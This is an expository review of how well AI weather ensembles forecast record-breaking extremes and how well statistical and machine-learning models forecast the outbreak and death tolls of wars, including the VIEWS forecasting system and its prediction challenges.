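| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Occurrence ratio (observed ÷ forecast) | Records hotter than every run |
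|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | (baseline) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

In this test, the physics ensemble underpredicted record-breaking extremes. Its probabilities added up to only about two-thirds of the number of records broken, while WeatherNext 2's added up to slightly more than the actual number. The corrected physics ensemble overpredicted by about 39%. It missed as few records outright as WeatherNext 2 did, partly because it gave too much probability to extremes overall. Ensembles that overpredict therefore do better in the last column, so the Brier score is the better guide to quality.

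During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London passed the local record for the month on the 19th. Twelve hours ahead, every physics run still predicted a temperature below the one in ECMWF's later analysis, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values near it.

The AI advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. About half the station records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. A likely reason is that a thermometer measures one spot, while a model's grid square covers hundreds of square kilometres and smooths out local peaks. A town relying on any of these ensembles without local adjustment would often see temperatures that no run had forecast.

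### Further beyond the record

A model could do well on narrowly broken records and still fail on the most extreme ones, so Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far beyond the old record each ensemble kept its advantage. They express this distance, or depth, in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes, so a depth of 2 is far outside past experience in any climate. They compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) with the physics ensemble over land in 2022.

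For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at a depth of 2. Ten days ahead, the advantage grew with depth from 2–10% to 26–46%. For cold, the advantage mostly persisted with depth but did not consistently grow.

The results for wind were weaker. GenCast-mini did worse than the physics ensemble throughout. WeatherNext 2, U-Cast and ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics ensemble at the old record at every range tested. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, however, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better, while WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were almost 5% worse.

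Most of the gain in the heat results came from avoiding false alarms. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. At a depth of 2, the physics ensemble forecast about eight times as many heat records as occurred, which left plenty of room for improvement. U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast more than twice as many as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast only about two-thirds as many. On the 28 records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble's, but 28 cases are too few to show that WeatherNext 2 generally underpredicts the deepest records.

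### Which records count depends on the data

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies used different grids, thresholds and reference data. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts mainly against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which ECMWF's forecasts start, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5.

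ERA5 and the operational analysis often differ on which cases are records. Using thresholds from ERA5, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Mountains account for part of the difference, because the operational analysis has finer detail. When ERA5 was the reference, the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the two AI ensembles three days ahead, but worse scores three and a half days ahead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble when ERA5 was the reference, but not when the operational analysis was.

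Van Velthoven and colleagues applied the same test to the models in the original dispute. They kept the forecasts and the list of 2020 temperature records fixed and changed only the data used to measure errors. Two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES forecast the strength more accurately with either dataset. The finding by Zhang and colleagues that physics-based forecasts do better on observed records is therefore better supported for wind than for temperature.

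### When the event is missing everywhere

A local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. A temperature of 40 °C was a record in London, but a global AI model's training data include many such temperatures from hotter countries. Success with local records therefore does not prove that a model can forecast an event unlike any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly by training an AI model called FourCastNet without the strongest storms. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter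 of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, and on data that kept the strong storms but had the same number of samples removed at random.

Sun and colleagues then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without them, pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as those of the other versions, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

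Averaging cannot explain this failure, because the versions differed only in their training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of an extrapolation limit than the growing errors on local records. But it covers one older point-forecast model and one type of event, so it does not show how a modern ensemble would perform.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the model forecast Category 5 tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses instead of from heat released by condensing water, and their winds relate to pressure differently. The model did benefit from strong tropical storms in another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed such storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model forecast that unseen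 Category 5 storms there would strengthen. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

Sun and colleagues note that rebalancing could not have solved the problem, because a modeller cannot give more weight to events that are missing from the data. They suggest adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for rain. Its model, StormGen, was trained without the longest and most intense storms but still generated storms beyond the range of its training data. This result does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because StormGen generates plausible storms for estimating risk and does not forecast what a particular storm will do.

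### What carries over to political crises

Squared-error training has this effect in any subject. A model that learns to forecast the average death toll will forecast too few extreme tolls even if it has learned everything it can from the data, and training on the logarithm of deaths changes the target to the average logarithm. The effect should be much stronger for politics than for weather, because political events are harder to predict. In the simple model above, forecasts that capture 90% of the variance exceed the 1-in-1,000 level about half as often as the outcomes do, and forecasts that capture a third of it almost never exceed that level. War deaths do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a month-ahead point forecast of a war could stay low even if the model was trained correctly.

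A similar dispute over reference data can arise in conflict forecasting. Researchers who count conflict deaths from different sources can disagree about which months were extreme, and a model may look better when they test it against the source it was trained on.

In the cyclone experiment, strong storms from another ocean helped the model because they worked in the same way as the storms it had to forecast, while equally deep storms of another kind did not. By analogy, pooling data from many countries may help a model forecast a civil war in a country that has had none, provided that the causes are similar. That similarity is more open to argument for wars than for storms, which meteorologists can check against known physics.

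The good results of the AI ensembles are harder to transfer to conflict forecasting. These weather models learned from about four decades of measurements of the whole atmosphere, taken several times a day, and the physical laws stayed the same throughout. Conflict models have hundreds of onsets at most to learn from, and no instrument measures what a government or rebel group intends to do. A war can also be ten times as deadly as any in the data, whereas even the most extreme temperatures exceed old records by a few degrees.

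## How well have models forecast the outbreak of wars?

In 2009 a Norwegian research team built a model that estimated each country's probability of armed conflict for every year up to 2050. The team published its forecasts in 2011, and ten years later some of its members compared them with what had happened. This test is stricter than those in most studies of conflict forecasting, because nobody can adjust a published forecast once the outcome is known.

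### Nine years of published forecasts

In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues (2013) classified each country in each year as having no armed conflict, minor conflict, or major conflict, which kills more than 1,000 people in a year. They used records from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely a country is to move from one category to another. The probabilities depend on population, age structure, infant mortality, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions and conditions in neighbouring countries.

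The forecasts come from simulation. For each country, the program uses the estimated probabilities to draw a conflict state for the next year at random. It then updates the conflict histories of the country and its neighbours, which changes the probabilities for the year after, and draws again. The program repeats the simulation many times, and a country's forecast for 2015 is the share of runs in which it is at war that year.

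Suppose a simplified version of such a simulation has only two states, peace and war, and that a war begins in 2% of peaceful years and continues into the next year 80% of the time.

| Years ahead | Chance of war if the country starts at peace | Chance of war if it starts at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 52% |
| 5 | 6% | 35% |
| 9 | 8% | 19% |

The forecast for the peaceful country never rises above about 9%, no matter how far ahead it extends. It would reach 30% only if the country's annual onset risk were roughly 9%. If the real rates are even roughly similar, most forecasts above 30% are for countries that are already at war or have just stopped fighting.

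Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, checked the forecasts for 2010 to 2018. At a 50% alarm threshold, the model caught 30% of the wars, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At a 30% threshold, it caught nearly 70%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. About 15% of countries had an internal conflict in 2009, so the table applies these rates to 1,000 country-years (one country in one year), 150 of them at war.

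| Alarm threshold | Wars caught | Wars missed | False alarms | Warnings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 105 | 5 | 50 |
| 30% | 105 | 45 | 30 | 135 |

Both rows use the same probabilities but different warning thresholds. At 50%, the model gives only one warning for every three wars. At 30%, it gives almost as many warnings as there are wars, and more than three-quarters of them are right.

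The figures also allow a rough check of the model's calibration. In this example, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% adds 85 warnings, of which 60 (71%) are right. The model had given all of these cases a probability between 30% and 50%, so if it had been calibrated, no more than half of them should have been at war. Its probabilities in that range were therefore too low, as long as more than about 7% of country-years were at war.

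In their original test, Hegre and colleagues fitted the model to data for 1970 to 2000 and used it to forecast 2007 to 2009. At a threshold of 30%, it caught 79% of conflicts and had a false positive rate of 8.5%. Both rates were lower after 2010, which also suggests that the model still ranked countries about as well but that its probabilities had become too low.

One possible reason is that the model forecast a more peaceful world. It predicted that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, with an especially strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa. The model missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011, and it had no input for political upheavals such as the Arab Spring. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), the fuller evaluation, reports that the model missed some important regional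 shifts and did worse on low-level conflicts than on major ones.

The model correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. It identified most of the minor conflicts that later became major ones, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. It was better at predicting which countries would have a war than when. For the United States, it gave a probability of about 10% in every year from 2010, higher than for many other Western countries. No civil war followed, which is unsurprising at 10% but isn't evidence that the model rated every peaceful country too low.

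### The hard problem

The recall figures for 2010 to 2018 include both wars that continued and wars that began, but a government that wants to prevent wars needs warnings of those that have not begun. Forecasters have had more success with continuing wars. Soltani and colleagues explain that a war in progress produces a steady flow of data on battles, deaths and troop movements, while a new one tends to break out suddenly.

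Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much of the apparent success of conflict forecasts comes from knowing where there has been recent fighting. They defined an onset as a month in which a country had at least one death from armed conflict after a month with none. By this broad definition, they found 2,112 onsets from 1989 to 2020, or 3.8% of the country-months in which one could have occurred.

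The risk of a new onset depends heavily on how long ago the last violence ended. It is close to 40% a month immediately afterwards, about 0.5% after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets came within two years of earlier violence, so many of them were conflicts resuming after a pause. Mueller and Rauh point out that policymakers learn little from warnings about such countries. Their "hard problem" is forecasting onsets in countries that have had no conflict deaths for ten years.

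Mueller and Rauh used newspaper articles to forecast outbreaks of conflict. They reduced more than four million articles to 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. For each country and month, the share of coverage on each topic was an input to a random forest. Other inputs were the time since the last month with any deaths, with at least 50 and with at least 500. They retrained the forest every month from 2005 to 2020 on the data available at the time and forecast the following month.

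The table gives the AUC of their forecasts for each set of inputs.

| Inputs | AUC, all onsets | AUC, after ten years without conflict deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In the hard cases, the model that used only three numbers about past violence did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.63). The interval for the model that also used news was 0.71 to 0.86. This difference did not show in the results for all onsets, where the news seemed to add nothing. For forecasts one year ahead, the gap between all onsets and the hard cases was even larger, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.73. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can foresee a war in a peaceful country.

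The trees in the random forest tend to split first on conflict history, then on news coverage once history no longer separates the cases. Before hard onsets, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in other months. They also wrote less about trade, transport and the economy before onsets, so part of the signal is a decline in ordinary business news.

An AUC of 0.79 is a real achievement for these cases, but the predicted probabilities are still low. Suppose the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for months before an onset and one for all other months. With a base rate of 0.2%, a country whose score was higher than in 99% of the other months would have only about a 1.5% risk of an onset in the following month. Even a calibrated model would forecast an average risk of about 0.7% in the months just before hard onsets, which is a 99.3% chance of continued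 peace.

Mueller and Rauh call a forecast conservative when it has a high threshold for a warning, and they treat the threshold as a policy choice. The threshold should be lower if wars do more harm, and higher if interventions are less effective or the forecasts less precise. The forecast risk in hard cases hardly ever reaches 10%, let alone 50%, so a threshold that works for countries just out of a war will miss almost all the hard cases.

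### Political instability and genocide

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, relied instead on a few slow-changing facts about each country. Its model, published by Goldstone and colleagues in 2010, became a standard reference in the field. Mueller and Rauh tested predictors drawn from it: the type of political institutions, the number of neighbouring countries in conflict and child mortality. These had some forecasting power between 2005 and 2020, but conflict history alone forecast onsets much better over the full set of cases. Adding these predictors to the model that used both conflict history and news did not consistently improve its forecasts.

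Mueller and Rauh also tested commodity prices, a favourite explanation of civil war among economists. They weighted the prices of 60 commodities by their importance to each country's exports and found that these too predicted conflict much less well than conflict history did. A factor can cause wars without being much use for forecasting them, for example if it changes the risk only slightly. Many of the standard indicators are also published years late, and some statistical agencies revise them afterwards, so testing a model on today's figures can give it information that no forecaster had at the time.

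The Atrocity Forecasting Project tried to forecast an even rarer event, the start of a genocide or politicide (the destruction of a group because of its political opposition). It listed the 15 countries most at risk from 2011 to 2015. New cases begin in about 0.5% of country-years, compared with about 1.8% for civil wars and 6.2% for coup attempts. The project used data up to 2010 on 19 inputs, some that change slowly, such as ethnic divisions, and others that change faster, such as elections and guerrilla warfare. It used a generalized additive model, which resembles logistic regression but lets the risk follow a curve as an input rises.

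Researchers often disagree about what counts as genocide, so Goldsmith and Butcher checked the list against three records of what happened: the task force's list of onsets, warnings from the UN's special advisers on genocide prevention, and cases that Genocide Watch, a campaign group, had classified as extermination.

| Record of events | Countries with an event | On the list of 15 | Recall | AUC |
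|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force onsets | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.96 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 0.81 |
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.86 |

The task force recorded onsets in the Central African Republic in 2013 and Iraq in 2014. The project had ranked the Central African Republic first, well before a coup in 2013 drew wider attention to it, but had left Iraq off the list. The other 14 countries on the list had no onset by this measure. Two events are too few to judge a model, since a random list of 15 of the 142 countries would have included at least one of them about 20% of the time. The AUC of 0.96 is also slightly too high to fit the list, since it could be at most 0.95 with 14 countries wrongly ranked above Iraq.

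The Genocide Watch result is stronger evidence of skill, because a random list would have included four or more of those nine countries less than 1% of the time. The UN figure leaves out Burundi, which was on the list and received a warning in 2015. Counting it would raise recall to 5 out of 13, or 38%. The project first presented its list in August 2012, after the violence in Libya and Syria had begun, so its hits in those two countries were not advance public warnings, although the model had used no data from after 2010.

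Goldsmith and Butcher also compared the project's forecasts with those of Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr, who published lists of 17 to 20 countries for single years. Measured against UN warnings in 2011, 2013 and 2015, the project's list had eight hits and 37 false alarms. Harff and Gurr had seven hits. Goldsmith and Butcher report a total of 40 false alarms for Harff and Gurr, but the yearly figures add up to 50. The corrected total lowers Harff and Gurr's share of correct warnings from 15% to 12%, compared with 18% for the project. The differences between the two sets of forecasts were not statistically significant.

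### How testing errors inflated a result

Good scores in conflict forecasting sometimes result from how the models were tested. The best-known example is a 2016 article in which Muchlinski and colleagues argued for random forests over logistic regression. Their data contained 115 civil war onsets in 7,140 country-years, or 1.6%. They reported that a random forest correctly predicted nine of 20 onsets in data it had not been trained on, while three versions of logistic regression predicted none.

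Two critiques reached the journal, *Political Analysis*, independently in 2017 and led to its first replication forum, as its editor explains in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill 2018). One was Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*. Cross-validation divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. It gives a reliable estimate of how well the model predicts new data only if the modeller makes every choice about the model without using the test part.

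Neunhoeffer and Sternberg showed how discarding non-events can inflate a model's scores. They generated 2,000 cases, about 5% of them events, with 90 inputs of pure noise, so a model should do no better than guessing. When they split the data first and discarded non-events only from the training parts, a random forest scored about as well as guessing. When they discarded non-events before splitting, the test parts, like the training parts, were half events, and every score was too high. Reporting how well the best model fitted its own training data inflated the scores even more.

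In a reanalysis of the civil war data, a random forest trained on 1945 to 1989 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.43 on those years but only 0.07 on 1990 to 2000. Random guessing would score about 0.016 if onsets were as common in the later years as in the data overall, so the forest probably kept some skill, but far less than its score on the training data suggested.

In the files posted with the article, the dataset for the test on new years lacked some of the inputs the model needed. Instead of computing predictions for the new cases, the code drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's predictions for its training data and assigned them to those cases. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg concluded that the test on new data had never taken place.

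In their reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues said that a team member had posted the wrong files and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis and got results close to the published ones. They acknowledged that two figures in the article were wrong, one of which implied an AUC of 0.97 when the correct value was 0.91. But they stood by their main finding, citing a 2017 study by Colaresi and Mahmood that also found random forests more accurate. They also objected to splitting the data at 1989 because the end of the Cold War abruptly changed the pattern of civil wars, but a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same change.

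The dispute also shows how easily people can mistake the effect of an alarm threshold for a flaw in the model. Another critic, Yu Wang, noted that the random forest raised many more false alarms than logistic regression. Muchlinski and colleagues answered that logistic regression avoids false alarms by predicting no onsets at all, which makes it right in 98.4% of cases. But a calibrated model will seldom give a probability as high as 50% for an event this rare, while a forest trained on equal numbers of onsets and non-onsets gives a probability of 50% when the true risk is about 1.6%. Counting hits at 50% for both models therefore sets a very low bar for an alarm from the forest and a very high one for logistic regression. The AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so it is better evidence for random forests than the hit counts.

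In their 2025 draft on conflict onsets, Soltani and colleagues warn that ordinary cross-validation mixes up the order of events, so a model can learn from 2015 and then "forecast" 2014. Testing on a single later period avoids this, but that period may contain hardly any onsets. They use temporal cross-validation, which trains on earlier months, tests on later ones, and repeats this for several periods. With this method, they found that monthly counts of political events improved forecasts of conflict onsets. Declarations of martial law, recent elections and censorship all contributed. Their findings support Mueller and Rauh's conclusion that fast-moving news provides information that slow indicators lack.

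### Which way the forecasts erred

The simulation model's best-known misses were Libya and Syria in 2011, where war grew out of sudden upheavals that the model had no way to detect. Iraq in 2014 was a different kind of miss, because the country had already been violent for years when the Atrocity Forecasting Project left it off its list.

For conflict as a whole, the 2013 model's mid-range probabilities were too low. Its forecasts stayed fixed for nine years and assumed a gradual decline in conflict. Class imbalance is unlikely to explain the low probabilities, because conflict was not very rare, occurring in about 15% of countries. VIEWS, by contrast, updates its forecasts every month. Hegre, Rød, Vesco and colleagues (2020) evaluated the forecasts it issued from July 2018 to December 2019 and found that it performed well compared with earlier test forecasts for 2015 to 2017. A model can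 perform well in such a comparison even if its probabilities are too high or too low.

A model can predict the total amount of conflict accurately and still be wrong about the number of onsets, because continuing wars make up most of the total. Even if it predicts the number of onsets correctly, it can be badly wrong about peaceful countries. Suppose half the country-months in Mueller and Rauh's data are hard cases, with an onset risk of 0.2%, while the average risk overall is 3.8%. The hard cases then account for fewer than 3% of onsets. If a model estimated the risk of each hard case at half its true value, its predicted number of onsets would fall by just over 1%, too little for any evaluator to notice.

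Rankings also cannot show whether the probabilities for new wars are too low, because halving every probability would change neither the AUC nor the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list of 15 countries. The results do show that models can find some of the countries at risk.

An evaluator could check whether a model's forecasts for long-peaceful countries are too low by adding them up separately and comparing the total with the number of wars that began. With 100 such countries and a true risk of 0.2% a month, about 24 onsets would be expected in ten years. If the model had predicted only 12, a standard test would detect the shortfall nearly nine times out of ten. But this calculation assumes that onsets are independent, and the wars of 2011 came in a cluster. A regional wave of uprisings could make sound forecasts look far too low, while a decade without one could hide a real shortfall.

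## How well have models forecast how deadly wars become?

When VIEWS began publishing forecasts in 2018, it gave only the probability of conflict in Africa. That probability does not distinguish a minor clash from a war like Syria's, so in 2022 the team added forecasts of how many people would die.

Death tolls are hard to forecast because most monthly totals are zero and a few are very large. *Forecasting fatalities* (ViEWS, 2022) uses Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts of deaths in fighting that involves at least one government. From 1990 to 2020, 87.5% of the monthly country totals were zero. The other 8,700 had a median of 28 deaths and an average of 173, and 87 of them exceeded 2,500.

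### How VIEWS forecasts deaths

VIEWS combines data on past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. Most months with deaths follow another month with deaths, so every model in the 2022 version uses earlier death counts.

The team tried 48 country-level models, built from nine sets of inputs and several algorithms. Hegre (2023), the team's leader, described the main algorithms in *Prediction of armed conflict* as random forests and boosted trees. Some models work in two stages, which suits data full of zeros. They estimate the probability that anyone will die, then the number of deaths if anyone does, and multiply the two. A country with a 5% chance of deadly fighting, and 200 expected deaths if it occurs, gets a forecast of 10 deaths.

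VIEWS then takes a weighted average of its models' forecasts, known as an ensemble. In the version that Hegre described, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best weights found so far, looked for the weights that minimised the average of

(ln(forecast + 1) − ln(deaths + 1))²

The 1 is there because zero has no logarithm.

Without the logarithm, a few months would dominate the result. The data contain more than 48,000 deaths for Ethiopia in June 2000. If a model forecast zero deaths, its squared error for that month would be about three million times the squared error for a month with the median toll of 28. The June figure is also partly an artefact, because UCDP could not date deaths that occurred on the border with Eritrea between January and June, and the team's procedure assigned them all to June. With logarithms, an error by a factor of ten counts about the same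 whether the toll is 100 or 10,000.

### What the logarithm does to a forecast

The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome. With logged deaths, the best forecast is instead

e^(average of ln(deaths + 1)) − 1

Suppose a country has a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none. The average is 100 deaths. The average logarithm is 1% of 9.21, or 0.092, which converts back to a forecast of about 0.1 deaths.

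| Chance of 10,000 deaths | Average outcome | Forecast that minimises logged error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 3,980 |

If a hundred countries each had a 1% chance of war, the expected total would be one war and 10,000 deaths, but the forecasts would add up to about 10 deaths. This forecaster knows every probability exactly, so the shortfall doesn't come from learning from too few events. A two-stage model could produce the correct average of 100 deaths per country. But its expected logged error would be about 25 times that of a forecast of 0.1 deaths, so the search for weights would tend to favour models that forecast fewer deaths.

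The effect is much smaller for a war that is certain to continue. If next month's death toll is equally likely to be 1,000 or 4,000, the average is 2,500 and the forecast that scores best on logged error is 2,000.

Hegre himself raised the problem, using the example of a country that has 49 months of peace and then a month with 1,000 deaths. The model's inputs never change, so it has to give the same forecast every month. The table shows the scores for four possible forecasts.

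| Monthly forecast | Total forecast over 50 months | Average squared error | Average squared error of logged deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 19,994 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 19,600 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 980,000 | 47 |

Only a forecast of 20 gives the right total. Its squared error is just 2% lower than that of a forecast of zero, and its logged error is ten times as high. When logged error is calculated on the total for the whole period instead of month by month, 20 scores better than zero. Hegre concluded that the best forecast would be a 98% chance of zero and a 2% chance of 1,000, which no single number can express.

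VIEWS's record fits this pattern. "We underpredict onset cases," Hegre told the audience. Its year-ahead forecasts also seem too low for some serious conflicts. Where VIEWS forecast 300 to 1,000 deaths in a country, about 90% of outcomes were above 800 deaths. Where it forecast 3 to 10, half the countries had at most one death, and 95% had fewer than 30.

### The escalation competition of 2020–21

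The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete at forecasting. Entrants in the first competition forecast changes in monthly deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, using data up to August 2020. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Yet the organisers concluded, in PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, that complex models were perhaps the best individual tools available.

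Whether any country-level entry beat a no-change forecast depended on the scoring measure. None did on a measure that added a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong. The scoring committee thought this measure favoured no change too heavily, so it ranked the entries by squared error instead and concluded that some did beat no change. The squared error was also flawed because it used the change in logged deaths. A rise from zero to 10 deaths counted slightly more than a rise from 10 to 100, which involves nine times as many additional deaths.

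The entries erred in both directions. For October 2020, almost all of the country-level models forecast too little violence in Tanzania, where fighting spread across the border from Mozambique, and too much in Libya and Burkina Faso. Nearly all also forecast a larger rise in violence in Ethiopia than occurred that month. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November. The organisers attributed a jump in the models' errors in February 2021 partly to an abrupt escalation in Tigray, where they noted that fighting had killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. Because only six months were scored, a few such events had a large effect on the results.

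### A benchmark that replays the past year

Entrants in the 2023/24 challenge had to forecast probabilities instead of single numbers, known as point forecasts. Hegre and colleagues argued that point forecasts are least useful before large-scale violence in a place that has seen little of it. Severe tension can last a long time without turning into war, so point forecasts stay close to zero. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but they call for different preparations.

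Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, using methods ranging from random forests on news topics to transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. The main task was to forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The organisers ranked the entries mainly by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a range of forecast outcomes with what happened.

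They also added a benchmark called Conflictology. At the country level, it takes the death tolls of the past 12 months and gives each an equal chance of recurring, 8.3%. On fine map grids, one version uses only the square's own history. Another adds the eight surrounding squares, which gives 108 past tolls, as *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains. The benchmark uses no data on politics, the economy or the news, and it does not model the causes of war.

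PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology ranked first for both countries and map squares. The closest entries for countries were a model of how countries move between states of conflict and a Bayesian regression. For map squares, the closest were tree-based models. These rankings were provisional because at least four months of the forecast year remained, and the organisers had planned a separate article on the final results.

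Conflictology's lead is strong evidence that recent violence contains much of the information that models can currently use. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) also supports this. Its neural network, HydraNet, used only the past pattern of violence in space and time, and it had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than VIEWS for all three types of violence tested. That comparison left out the Middle East and used an older version of VIEWS, from 2020.

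Conflictology's lead does not show that replaying the past is a good way to foresee new wars. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, Conflictology gives it a 100% chance of another month without any. Suppose the true chance of a war that kills 1,000 people next month is 0.2%. A forecast with the correct probabilities has an expected CRPS of 1.996, and a forecast that rules out war has one of 2.000 (lower is better). The difference is only 0.2%, and a slightly better forecast for one large ongoing war could affect a model's overall score far more.

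Average scores depend heavily on such wars. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so a model that always forecasts zero scores the average number of deaths per country per month, which was 56.84 from 2018 to 2023. With about 200 countries, an error of 1,000 deaths in one country affects the average as much as an error of five in every country.

The two secondary scores are even less sensitive to catastrophe. One groups death tolls into bins, with a single bin for all months with more than 1,000 deaths, so a forecast of 2,000 deaths scores as well as one of 20,000 when 20,000 people die. It also limits the penalty for ruling out an outcome that then occurs. The other uses a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes and ignores how a forecast spreads probability beyond that range. The organisers had practical reasons for these choices, since forecasts made of 1,000 samples estimate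 the far tail poorly.

### Four wars outside recent history

Conflictology's design determines in advance what it can forecast. In test forecasts for past years, it always used the 12 months of data ending in October of the year before the forecast year.

| War | Months that Conflictology would replay |
|---|---|
| Tigray, from November 2020 | November 2018 to October 2019 |
| Full-scale invasion of Ukraine, from February 2022 | November 2020 to October 2021 |
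| Sudan, from April 2023 | November 2021 to October 2022 |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | November 2021 to October 2022 |

All four periods ended before the war began. The country-level benchmark therefore gave zero probability to any month deadlier than the worst one in the earlier period. In live use, it would start to adjust once the first violent months entered its data, but each new month would at first be only one of twelve equally likely outcomes.

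VIEWS missed the invasion of Ukraine because in early 2022 it made forecasts only for Africa and the Middle East. The team pointed out that these regions had accounted for about 90% of the world's conflict deaths over the previous 20 years. However, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than in any other country. Since the invasion, VIEWS has extended its country forecasts to the whole world.

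### The forecast for 2026

VIEWS projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half the 59,600 recorded there in 2025 up to the time of the forecast. Its ten highest projected death tolls for 2026 add up to 51,600, which is also below that 2025 figure for Ukraine.

PRIO acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative, and its use of logged error could be one reason. Suppose that in every month of 2026 Ukraine had a 90% chance of 6,000 deaths and a 10% chance of none. The expected toll for the year would be 64,800, but the forecast that minimises logged error would be about 30,000. A fairly small chance of peace would be enough to produce a projection close to the published one. The 2026 forecast comes from a newer version than the one Hegre described, so this explanation applies only if logged error still plays the same role.

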